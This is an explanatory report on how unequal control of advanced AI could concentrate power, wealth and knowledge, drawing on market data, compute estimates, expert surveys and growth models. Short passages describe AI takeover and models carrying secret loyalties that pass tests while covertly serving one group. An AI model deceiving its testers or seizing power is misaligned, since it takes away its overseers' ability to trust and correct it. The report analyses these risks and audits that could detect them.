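# How Unequal Control of Advanced AI Could Concentrate Power, Wealth and Knowledge

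## What concentration of power through AI means

Concentration of power through artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when AI leaves fewer people able to get the outcomes they want when others resist. Few organisations can afford to build the most capable systems, and developers and governments restrict access to some of them for fear of misuse. Whoever has such systems may gain an advantage in business, research, war and politics. It is unclear how large that advantage would be, or whether laws, elections and competition would contain it.

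An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust by training the model on large amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Training and running one requires computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A developer that keeps its weights private sells access to the model. Customers send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can raise the price, refuse a request or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough compute can run the model without the developer's permission. However, serving a large model to many users still requires the same scarce chips.

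Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human ability in nearly every field. The more extreme arguments about power depend on AI reaching one of these levels, because an organisation whose AI falls well short of AGI still needs many people. Controlled development means that a government or developer deliberately limits who may build, hold or use advanced AI. One example is a company that uses a model internally but withholds it from the public.

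### Power, and four things that can concentrate

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that a person can carry out their own will "despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs adapt this definition to AI in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describing power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against other people's opposition. Under both definitions, power is partly relative, so AI could make everybody richer and better informed and still concentrate power if it did far more for a few people than for the rest.

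Concentration of income is the easiest to measure, but concentration of productive capacity, the ability to get large things done, may matter more. Large projects have always required many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Employers had to recruit these workers, pay them and persuade them that the work was at least acceptable. An organisation that could use AI workers instead would need chips, electricity and access to a good model.

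Knowledge can become concentrated when only a few actors can make certain discoveries, or when a few actors control what everyone else learns, for instance through the AI systems that select news and answer questions. Political authority is the ability to make rules that bind other people and to command the police and armies that enforce them.

These four often occur together, but not always. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its AI widely available and still captures almost all of the economic benefit, so income becomes concentrated even as productive capacity spreads. The head of a security service may have great authority but only a civil servant's salary. People can use money to gain influence or authority to direct money, but doing so takes effort and sometimes fails. Record profits at AI companies are therefore only weak evidence, on their own, about who controls a legislature.

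Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. 80,000 Hours sets a similarly high threshold, which is that a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. It points out that even seizing the most powerful government in the world would fall short of this, since no single institution makes all such decisions today. Much milder shifts in power would still matter to the people who lose out.

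### The present distribution

80,000 Hours says that no country today earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. The claim about companies is accurate, but the one about countries depends on how output is measured.

At market exchange rates, the United States produces more than a quarter of world output. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118.2 trillion. The American economy produced about $30.8 trillion of that, or 26%, and its share was already above a quarter in 2024. No country exceeds a quarter after an adjustment for purchasing power, which accounts for the same money buying more in poorer countries. On that basis, China leads with 19.8% of world output in 2026 and the United States has 14.5%, according to Statistics Times' *projected world gdp ranking* (2026), which uses IMF data. Purchasing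 power is the better guide to living standards, and probably to what a government can get from its own soldiers and officials. Market exchange rates are more relevant for buying AI chips, which trade at world prices.

To estimate a large company's share of the world economy, 80,000 Hours divided Walmart's revenue of $680 billion by world output of $110 trillion and got about 0.6%. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Amazon had overtaken Walmart, with revenue of just over $700 billion in 2025. Because the world economy has also grown, Amazon's share is again about 0.6%. If anything, this method overstates the share, because a retailer's revenue includes what it paid suppliers for the goods, while world output counts only the value each business adds.

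The profit figures are more worrying. The world's 500 largest companies earned $3.39 trillion in 2025 and employed 70.2 million people, according to Fortune (2026). The "Magnificent Seven", a group of American technology companies that includes Amazon, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia, made $608 billion that year, equal to 18% of the 500 companies' profits.

AI would affect a world where political authority is already very unequal and much power is concentrated, though no one actor is close to holding most of it. According to 80,000 Hours, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, while almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Over 800 million live on less than $3 a day.

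The inputs to AI are much more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. They also report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. If AI stays one industry among many, those shares are a problem for competition regulators. If AI comes to do much of the work in every industry, the relevant baseline moves from the 0.6% towards the two-thirds.

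There are early signs that AI demand is affecting whole economies. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that 32 countries now account for 95% of global growth, compared with 54 in April. The United States and China make up more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment. The growth figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the IMF attributes the change to both AI and a wartime shock to oil and gas supplies, and because one year's growth can shift quickly without much change in who owns what.

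### People using AI, and AI acting alone

In an AI takeover, the scenario that has received the most attention from AI safety researchers, AI systems pursue their own aims and take power from everyone, including the people who built them. In human power concentration, some people use AI that obeys them to dominate everyone else. 80,000 Hours also describes gradual disempowerment, in which society hands over so much work and so many decisions to AI that most or all people lose their influence without anyone having planned it. It acknowledges that there is no clear boundary between human and AI concentration of power, and that many scenarios would involve some of both.

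The distinction matters because of alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Successful alignment would remove the main cause of AI takeover, but it would not improve the intentions of the people giving the instructions.

Solving alignment could strengthen the position of the people who control advanced AI. A head of state today depends on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, and a chief executive depends on a board and senior managers. Any of them can refuse an order, leak it, or carry it out so slowly that it fails. Leaders have to keep enough of these people content, which limits what they can attempt. Stead and Hobbs argue that loyal AI systems could weaken or displace this coalition. The more dependably AI obeys its operator, the less the operator needs anyone's consent. 80,000 Hours suggests that fear of a misaligned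 AI turning on them might deter people from trying to seize power, a deterrent that solving alignment would remove.

Developers could align AI with something broader than the operator's wishes, for example by training it to obey the law or to refuse any part in a coup. This would help, and it is among the proposals for prevention. But somebody still has to choose the target and verify that the system meets it, and by default that is the organisation holding the weights. The hard case is a system with a secret loyalty, which behaves as intended in tests while covertly serving one person or group, and is perfectly aligned with them. Researchers have shown that they can train models with hidden objectives, although 80,000 Hours describes the examples so far as very basic and easy to detect.

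The two dangers can also require opposite policies. A single developer with no rivals would have less reason to cut corners on safety, and fewer people could misuse dangerous capabilities if only one actor held them. But competition to become that actor could lead the competitors to take reckless risks. 80,000 Hours thinks it unclear whether concentrated power would, on balance, raise or lower the other risks from AI. Some measures help with both dangers. For example, an audit that searches a model for hidden objectives is useful whether a person planted them or they arose by accident in training.

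### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the broadest survey of expert opinion to cover power concentration alongside other AI risks. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

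The 272 experts considered 24 risks, and each rated severity only for the risks in which they claimed expertise. For "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", 80 did so. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to what they expected over the following five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity.

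| Risk | Mean severity, practices unchanged | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, practices unchanged (95% interval) | Same chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
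| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The 18% covers much more than the chance of a world dictatorship. The item combined concentrated power with unfairly shared benefits and rising inequality, so an expert could give it a high score without expecting anyone to seize a government. The threshold for catastrophe was also very uneven. Financial losses of $100 billion, less than a thousandth of one year's world output, were enough, but the political threshold was global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. An authoritarian takeover that stopped short of that counted only as "severe". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different ones in mind. Extreme political concentration is a much narrower event and needs separate estimates.

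The number may be too high even for the broad item. The panellists were specialists in AI risk without track records as forecasters, and earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues list power centralisation among the risks on which the panel disagreed more, because it lacked historical cases on which to base an estimate.

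The comparisons between risks are probably more reliable than the percentages, because a general tendency to alarm would raise all of them. Power centralisation is within 0.02 points of the top-ranked risk, a gap too small to be meaningful. Pragmatic efforts cut its estimated chance of catastrophe by about two-fifths, compared with more than half for competitive dynamics. One participant called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", arguing that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. When the whole panel, including people who don't specialise in this risk, picked the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

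### From costly inputs to political control

The argument that expensive chips could lead to concentrated political control has several steps. Frontier models need so much compute that few firms can build them. If one firm's AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, that firm may pull ahead of the others. Safety restrictions may further limit who has access. As AI takes over paid work, income moves from workers to the owners of AI and other capital. Those who control the best systems also gain an advantage in research and over countries that have none. A government that draws its revenue from a few AI companies then has less reason to listen to its citizens, who can put less pressure on it by withholding their labour.

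Any of these links can fail. Cheaper methods could let many more companies build frontier AI. The feedback from AI into AI research might weaken, allowing laggards to catch up. Those who restrict access could extend it to legislatures and independent auditors as well as the developer's executives. Competition between suppliers could pass most of the gains to customers, and wages could rise if the tasks that only people can do became the bottleneck. Voters, courts and the press hold power now and have good reason to defend it, but they can do so only if they can see what is happening.

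A chain is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If there were five independent links, each with a 70% chance of holding, all five would hold about 17% of the time. But these links are not independent. 80,000 Hours argues that wealth, control of information and control of institutions reinforce one another, so the process becomes harder to stop if it is not stopped early. Some routes also skip some of the links. For example, a government that took over its country's leading AI developer by force would not need to win the market first.

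## Why few firms can build the most advanced AI

A developer has to spend billions of dollars on a frontier model before it can sell any access, but serving each customer afterwards costs little. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argues that this cost structure favours large developers and could leave very few in the market. Competition was nevertheless fierce when the paper was written, and in many respects it still is.

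### High fixed costs and low running costs

In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a vast body of text and other data. This is a fixed cost, the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a billion. Fine-tuning, further training that adapts the model to a purpose such as checking computer code, adds a smaller fixed cost for each purpose. Running the model, or inference, uses chip time and electricity for every request. Because one model can serve many industries, a developer can spread the cost of pre-training across all of them.

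The average cost of a unit of AI work is then

average cost = F/q + c

where F is the fixed cost, q is the number of units the firm sells, and c is the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose that F is $10 billion and c is $1. A firm that sells 10 billion units has an average cost of $2. A rival with an equally good model that sells only 1 billion units has an average cost of $11. At a price of $3, the larger firm makes a profit of $10 billion and the smaller one loses $8 billion, even though each request costs them the same to serve.

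The disadvantage shrinks quickly as the rival grows. If it sold 5 billion units, half as many as the leader, its average cost would be $3, and a better product or a rich parent company could make up the difference. The cost structure therefore disadvantages small firms much more than a large firm in second place.

The same arithmetic limits how many firms can survive. If n equal firms share total sales of Q at a price of p, each earns (p − c)Q/n above its running costs and must cover F from that, so n cannot exceed (p − c)Q/F. With total sales of 11 billion units and a price of $3, the limit is 2.2, so at most two firms can survive. If F triples and nothing else changes, even a single firm loses money at that price. If demand also triples, two firms can survive again. Korinek and Vipra argue that rising costs increasingly push the market towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve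 the market more cheaply than several, but they think it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

The $10 billion in the example is a realistic value for F. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and a finding that spending on such training runs had roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a comparable run would cost about $3.8 billion by the end of 2026. These figures leave out the experiments that come before the final run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a database from a research group that tracks AI computing, those experiments took most of the research compute at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2024.

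OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. That implies about $8 billion of research compute in 2025, and about $25 billion in 2026 if the split stays the same, excluding salaries. The even split also means that serving customers is expensive in total, though each request costs little. Makers of ordinary software can supply another customer for almost nothing, so they benefit more from scale than AI developers do.

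### Chips, data and people

Compute is the largest input to a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated how much compute five American developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
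| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimated ranges for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's compute overlap so much that either could have had the most. On the central estimates, OpenAI had slightly less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. That lead is substantial, but much smaller than the tenfold difference in sales that ruined the smaller firm in the example.

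OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it on multi-year contracts from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expected to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. A newcomer would have to persuade suppliers and lenders that it could meet commitments of this size. It might also have to wait for electricity, since a new American power station typically waits about five years for a grid connection.

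Data is a less obvious barrier. Developers have already used much of the good text on the public internet, and many publishers now block the programs that collect it. Korinek and Vipra report that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's program. The shortage favours companies such as Google and Meta, which have data from their own services. Developers can also train on text generated by other models, but generating it takes compute, so a firm that does this needs even more chips.

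Skilled researchers tend to join developers with large supplies of chips, because they need the chips to test ideas about frontier models. They also benefit from working alongside one another. New entrants therefore have to pay people a premium to leave the leading developers. Universities cannot easily increase the supply of researchers, because they have little compute and are losing potential teachers to industry. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

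### How the market could tip

A market tips when an early advantage reinforces itself until one or a very few firms have nearly all the customers. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. A first mover showed that the business was possible, and rivals rushed in. They all accepted losses, each hoping to be the one that survived. Eventually the losses became too large, most rivals closed or sold themselves, and the survivors earned monopoly profits.

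Four forces drove that process, and they apply unevenly to AI. Economies of scale are at least as strong in AI as they were for platforms. Network effects, where a service becomes more useful as other people join it, are much weaker, because one ChatGPT user gains little from another. Inertia helps any firm that already has customers. The fourth force is a data feedback loop, in which users generate data that improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra think this loop matters but note that user data is not the main source of improvement. They add a force that platforms lacked, which is that a developer with the best model can use it to help build the next one, and so might pull further ahead.

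The economist Joshua Gans has shown that even a strong data loop can favour the laggard over the leader if each additional batch of data improves a model much less than the last. The leader then gains little from its millions of extra users, while the laggard's model is still improving quickly.

Gans's *Is market power in AI inevitable?* considers the wider question of market power, a firm's ability to keep its price above its cost without losing its customers. The post, which Gans had Claude write, summarizes his survey paper. It distinguishes the markets for training data, input data (which a model needs while in use) and predictions. Established firms start ahead in all three. A start-up that gets its product into use can gather fresh data and catch up, but it may still fail if customers reach AI mainly through another firm's platform, because an established firm can then keep those customers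 even with an inferior model. Gans concludes that established firms need not win. Well-designed rules on data sharing could give start-ups a chance, though heavy-handed ones could stifle competition.

If he is right, access to customers may protect an established firm for longer than its data does. It therefore matters who owns the businesses that supply the model developer and those that sell its models to customers.

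### Owning the suppliers and the sales channels

Vertical integration means that one company controls several successive stages of production. For example, a cloud company might rent chips to AI developers and also have its own model. When chips are scarce, it can supply its own researchers first and charge the other developers more, or turn them away. Those developers' models then become worse or more expensive, and their customers gradually switch to the cloud company's model. Economists call this foreclosure. It can also happen when AI products are sold to customers, if a company that sells office software makes its own model the default and rivals have to persuade customers to pay for a second one.

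Integration also has benefits. When separate firms control successive stages, each adds its own profit margin, but a single owner can charge less by adding only one. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* reports that Google gets about three-quarters of its compute from AI chips it designs itself. Google holds around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022 and depends on Nvidia much less than other large buyers do.

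Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Since Meta's holdings are large, Stead and Hobbs's figure of over two-thirds for Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone is probably somewhat too high. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so a new developer could in principle bid for capacity now used for other work. It would still have to rent mostly from these five owners, and all of them except Oracle also build models.

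So far, the owners have been more willing to rent to rivals than the foreclosure argument implies. SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, although its own AI division competes with them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis of company filings, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029. Anthropic gets chips that it could not have built in time, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so a competitor could quickly withdraw them.

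Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence. It has begun to buy some chips itself and install them in data centres that other companies operate, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. Suppliers have little formal say over Anthropic, and any leverage they have comes mainly from the chips. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before offering shares to the public, describes the holders of its non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners".

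### Concentration further up the supply chain

The companies that own data centres depend on suppliers that have far fewer competitors than they do. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each stage of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

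| Stage | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by usage | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
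| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and packaging joins the two into a working chip. Lithography machines print the circuits, and only ASML makes machines that can print the finest ones. The last two rows show shares by country because the main risk there is that a government restricts exports.

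Akimitsu argues that the danger with refined materials is losing access to them, since their price hardly matters. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a chipmaker could easily absorb a doubling of its price, but could not make the chip without it. China began to require licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Other countries could recover gallium from the ore that aluminium producers everywhere already process, if they built the equipment.

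A monopoly over an input doesn't by itself create a monopoly over models. Nvidia supplied every leading developer that Korinek and Vipra examined, and a supplier usually earns more when several customers compete for its product. A bottleneck in packaging or lithography limits how many chips the whole industry gets, but it would determine which developer wins only if the supplier or its government favoured some developers over others.

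The score for models is the least reliable number in the table. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many developers' models. People who use such a service are unusually willing to switch models, and Akimitsu warns that it doesn't cover the whole market. Other measures suggest more concentration. The same formula gives about 2,200 when applied to the compute of the five developers that Epoch AI covered, although leaving out other developers raises that number. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together received 69% of spending on generative AI. Counting them as one seller would put the index above 4,700. Frontier AI is probably above the agencies' threshold when measured by revenue or compute, but much less concentrated than the stages that supply its chips.

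### Price cuts, new entrants and short leads

Prices and profits are more direct evidence of market power than a high index, since an efficient firm can win a large share by offering a better deal. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months, and that the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs. Economists expect such low prices when firms sell close substitutes. Once a developer has paid the training cost F, it is better off selling at any price above the running cost c than losing the sale, but if every developer charges c, none recovers F.

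Prices no longer look quite so low. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. Tully reports that in the second quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion, or more than two dollars for each dollar spent. Its adjusted operating profit for the first half of 2026 was only 10% of revenue, even without counting the cost of paying employees in shares. Most of the gap between price and running cost therefore went on research, staff and other expenses. A firm with strong market power would normally earn more, though one growing this fast may prefer to spend its potential profit on its next model.

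New firms have also risen quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model in September 2023, but by November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original version. xAI (now SpaceXAI) reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had annualised revenue of $47 billion by May 2026, and Fortune (2026) judged that it seemed to have narrowly overtaken OpenAI. By the end of October, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion.

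Entry is still difficult despite these examples. xAI had the backing of one of the world's richest people, yet it ranked fifth in compute in 2025 and now rents some of its capacity to competitors. Smaller developers have fared worse. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Google made a similar arrangement with Character.ai, as did Amazon with Adept. Korinek and Vipra link these deals to the rising cost of staying at the frontier.

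An expensive model can lose its advantage within months. In a November 2024 public ranking based on users' comparisons of pairs of answers, the scores implied that OpenAI's latest model would beat the best model from Anthropic, the fourth-placed developer, 58% of the time. The same OpenAI model would beat the original GPT-4, then 20 months old, 71% of the time. A developer that stopped training new models would soon have fallen behind several competitors.

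Something similar happened to Anthropic in 2026. Its revenue grew by 147% between the first and second quarters but by only 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes much of the slowdown to the quality of Anthropic's models. Users disliked several of them and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) offers another possible explanation, that demand for Anthropic's products is approaching saturation. If Mowshowitz is right, customers moved to a competitor within a single quarter, which would be hard to do in a market that had tipped to one firm.

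Open-weight models put a further limit on prices. The best of them trail the best closed models by some months. In the November 2024 ranking, the leading closed model would have beaten Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 about 60% of the time. A customer satisfied with an open model can rent chips and run it, so a closed developer can charge extra only for the difference in quality. By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, although its users are probably more sensitive to price than most.

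This limit depends on somebody continuing to pay for models and give them away. Meta could afford to because it made its money from advertising, but its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A lag of some months makes little difference to a firm that summarises documents, but it could be decisive for a bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest model.

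### A few firms, for now

The evidence fits competition among a few firms better than it fits a monopoly. Several developers have compute of the same order of magnitude, different firms have held the lead, and Anthropic's profits are modest. But only firms that can raise tens of billions of dollars can compete, and the number of such firms could fall.

Whether the market can support several developers depends largely on demand keeping up with costs. OpenAI's compute budget is roughly tripling in a year. Revenue would have to grow by about 32% a quarter to match that, and Anthropic's was still growing faster in the third quarter, at 45%. This comparison is rough because it sets one company's costs against another's sales, and some of Anthropic's growth may have come at its rivals' expense. But it suggests that the market has recently been growing fast enough to support several developers,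 though by a smaller margin than at the start of 2026.

A slump could concentrate the market faster than a boom. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its computing costs are locked in. Tully counted $630 billion in computing contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. If revenue stalled, a developer with such obligations might have to merge or sell itself to one of the companies it owes. Google and Meta could hold out longer because their other businesses can pay for their chips. The shake-out would then resemble the one among digital platforms, and the survivors might be the companies that already own most of the compute.

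Four or five rivals are usually enough to keep prices down, but they offer customers less protection against being shut out. If all of them refused to serve a customer, that customer would have to rely on an open-weight model some months behind theirs.

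## How a short lead in AI could become a large one

The leading AI developers are only a few months apart, which gives whoever is in front a modest commercial advantage. That advantage could grow if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because each month of lead would then represent more progress. The leader's capability lead, meaning how much more its best AI can do than its rivals' AI, could then widen even if its lead in months stayed the same.

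### The leading company's position

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Developers already rely on it to find and patch security flaws quickly enough, and auditors and police may come to depend on it too. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks this dependence would be precarious even if AI did exactly what its developers intended.

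Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. Cotra sees a good chance that if a company has a lead of a few months when AI matches people at AI research, its AI would soon be vastly more powerful than its competitors'. Others could then defend against that company's AI only by using it. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, a government that relied on it would in effect be employing double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military. Cotra stresses that the outcome depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks the government would more likely nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, which would give the executive branch a great deal of control over the most advanced models.

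*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives reasons to expect such rapid improvement. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, faster and faster. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year, and techniques applied after pre-training add roughly another factor of three, by Anthropic's informal estimate. Together, these gains are equivalent to training compute growing more than 30-fold a year. Once AI's total cognitive labour rivals humanity's, total research effort would start to grow at roughly AI's pace, and the paper forecasts a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

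If progress were ten times faster, a three-month lead would be equivalent to a lead of two and a half years at the old pace. In the paper's replay of the twentieth century at that speed, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. A country three months ahead would be almost halfway from the discovery to the test before its rival started. Governments would have a tenth of the usual time to decide how to respond to each development.

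### A three-month lead under two kinds of growth

Suppose that two developers follow the same path and one is three months behind. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, which is METR's latest estimate for one measure of it, the leader's advantage is

2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8

and it stays at 1.8 for as long as the growth continues. A leader whose AI could handle 27-hour tasks would have a rival whose AI could handle 15-hour tasks. A year later the figures would be about 270 and 150 hours. The difference in hours would be ten times as large, but the ratio would be the same.

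A single, permanent speed-up would raise the ratio once. If capability began to double every 1.8 months, a three-month lead would be worth a factor of 3.2. For the ratio to keep rising, growth has to keep accelerating. The simplest formula with this property is hyperbolic growth:

A(t) = 1/(k(T − t))

Here A is the leader's capability at time t, k is a constant that sets the scale, and T is a limit date at which the formula gives infinite capability. The percentage growth rate is proportional to capability, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The rival's capability at time t is what the leader's was three months earlier, or 1/(k(T − t + 3)) with time in months. Dividing the leader's capability by the rival's gives the leader's advantage, 1 + 3/(T − t).

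| Months before the leader's limit date | Time until the leader's next doubling | Leader's advantage, hyperbolic growth | Leader's advantage, exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 months | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 6 weeks | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 weeks | 4 | 1.8 |

Until about four months before T, the leader has a smaller lead than it would have under exponential growth. If AI progress followed this kind of curve, the top companies would look closely matched until quite late.

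In any real process, chips, electricity or time for experiments would run out and slow growth before it reached the limit. If both developers then approached the same ceiling, the rival would arrive three months after the leader, and most of the gap would close. By then, the leader might have used its temporary advantage to do things its rivals could not undo.

The units are also only illustrative. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that no scale of AI capability has steps of equal size, as a thermometer does. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. An AI that is "twice as capable" in the table therefore need not be twice as useful or give its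 owner twice the power.

### Evidence that progress is accelerating

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

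This growth is very fast, but it isn't clearly accelerating. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days on its original tasks and 89 days on a revised set, so changing the tasks alone can shift the estimate by 20 days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one. On this evidence, a three-month lead would still mean a time horizon about 1.8 times as long.

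The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Time horizons are measured on self-contained tasks that a computer can score, so they leave out much of what researchers do. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that takes more judgement, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to check, and warns that other work may not have sped up as much.

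OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the in-house research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their abilities were uneven, though, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

These percentages cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will understate that improvement. The figures also leave out decisions about what to study. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, said that people still set the company's research priorities and that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

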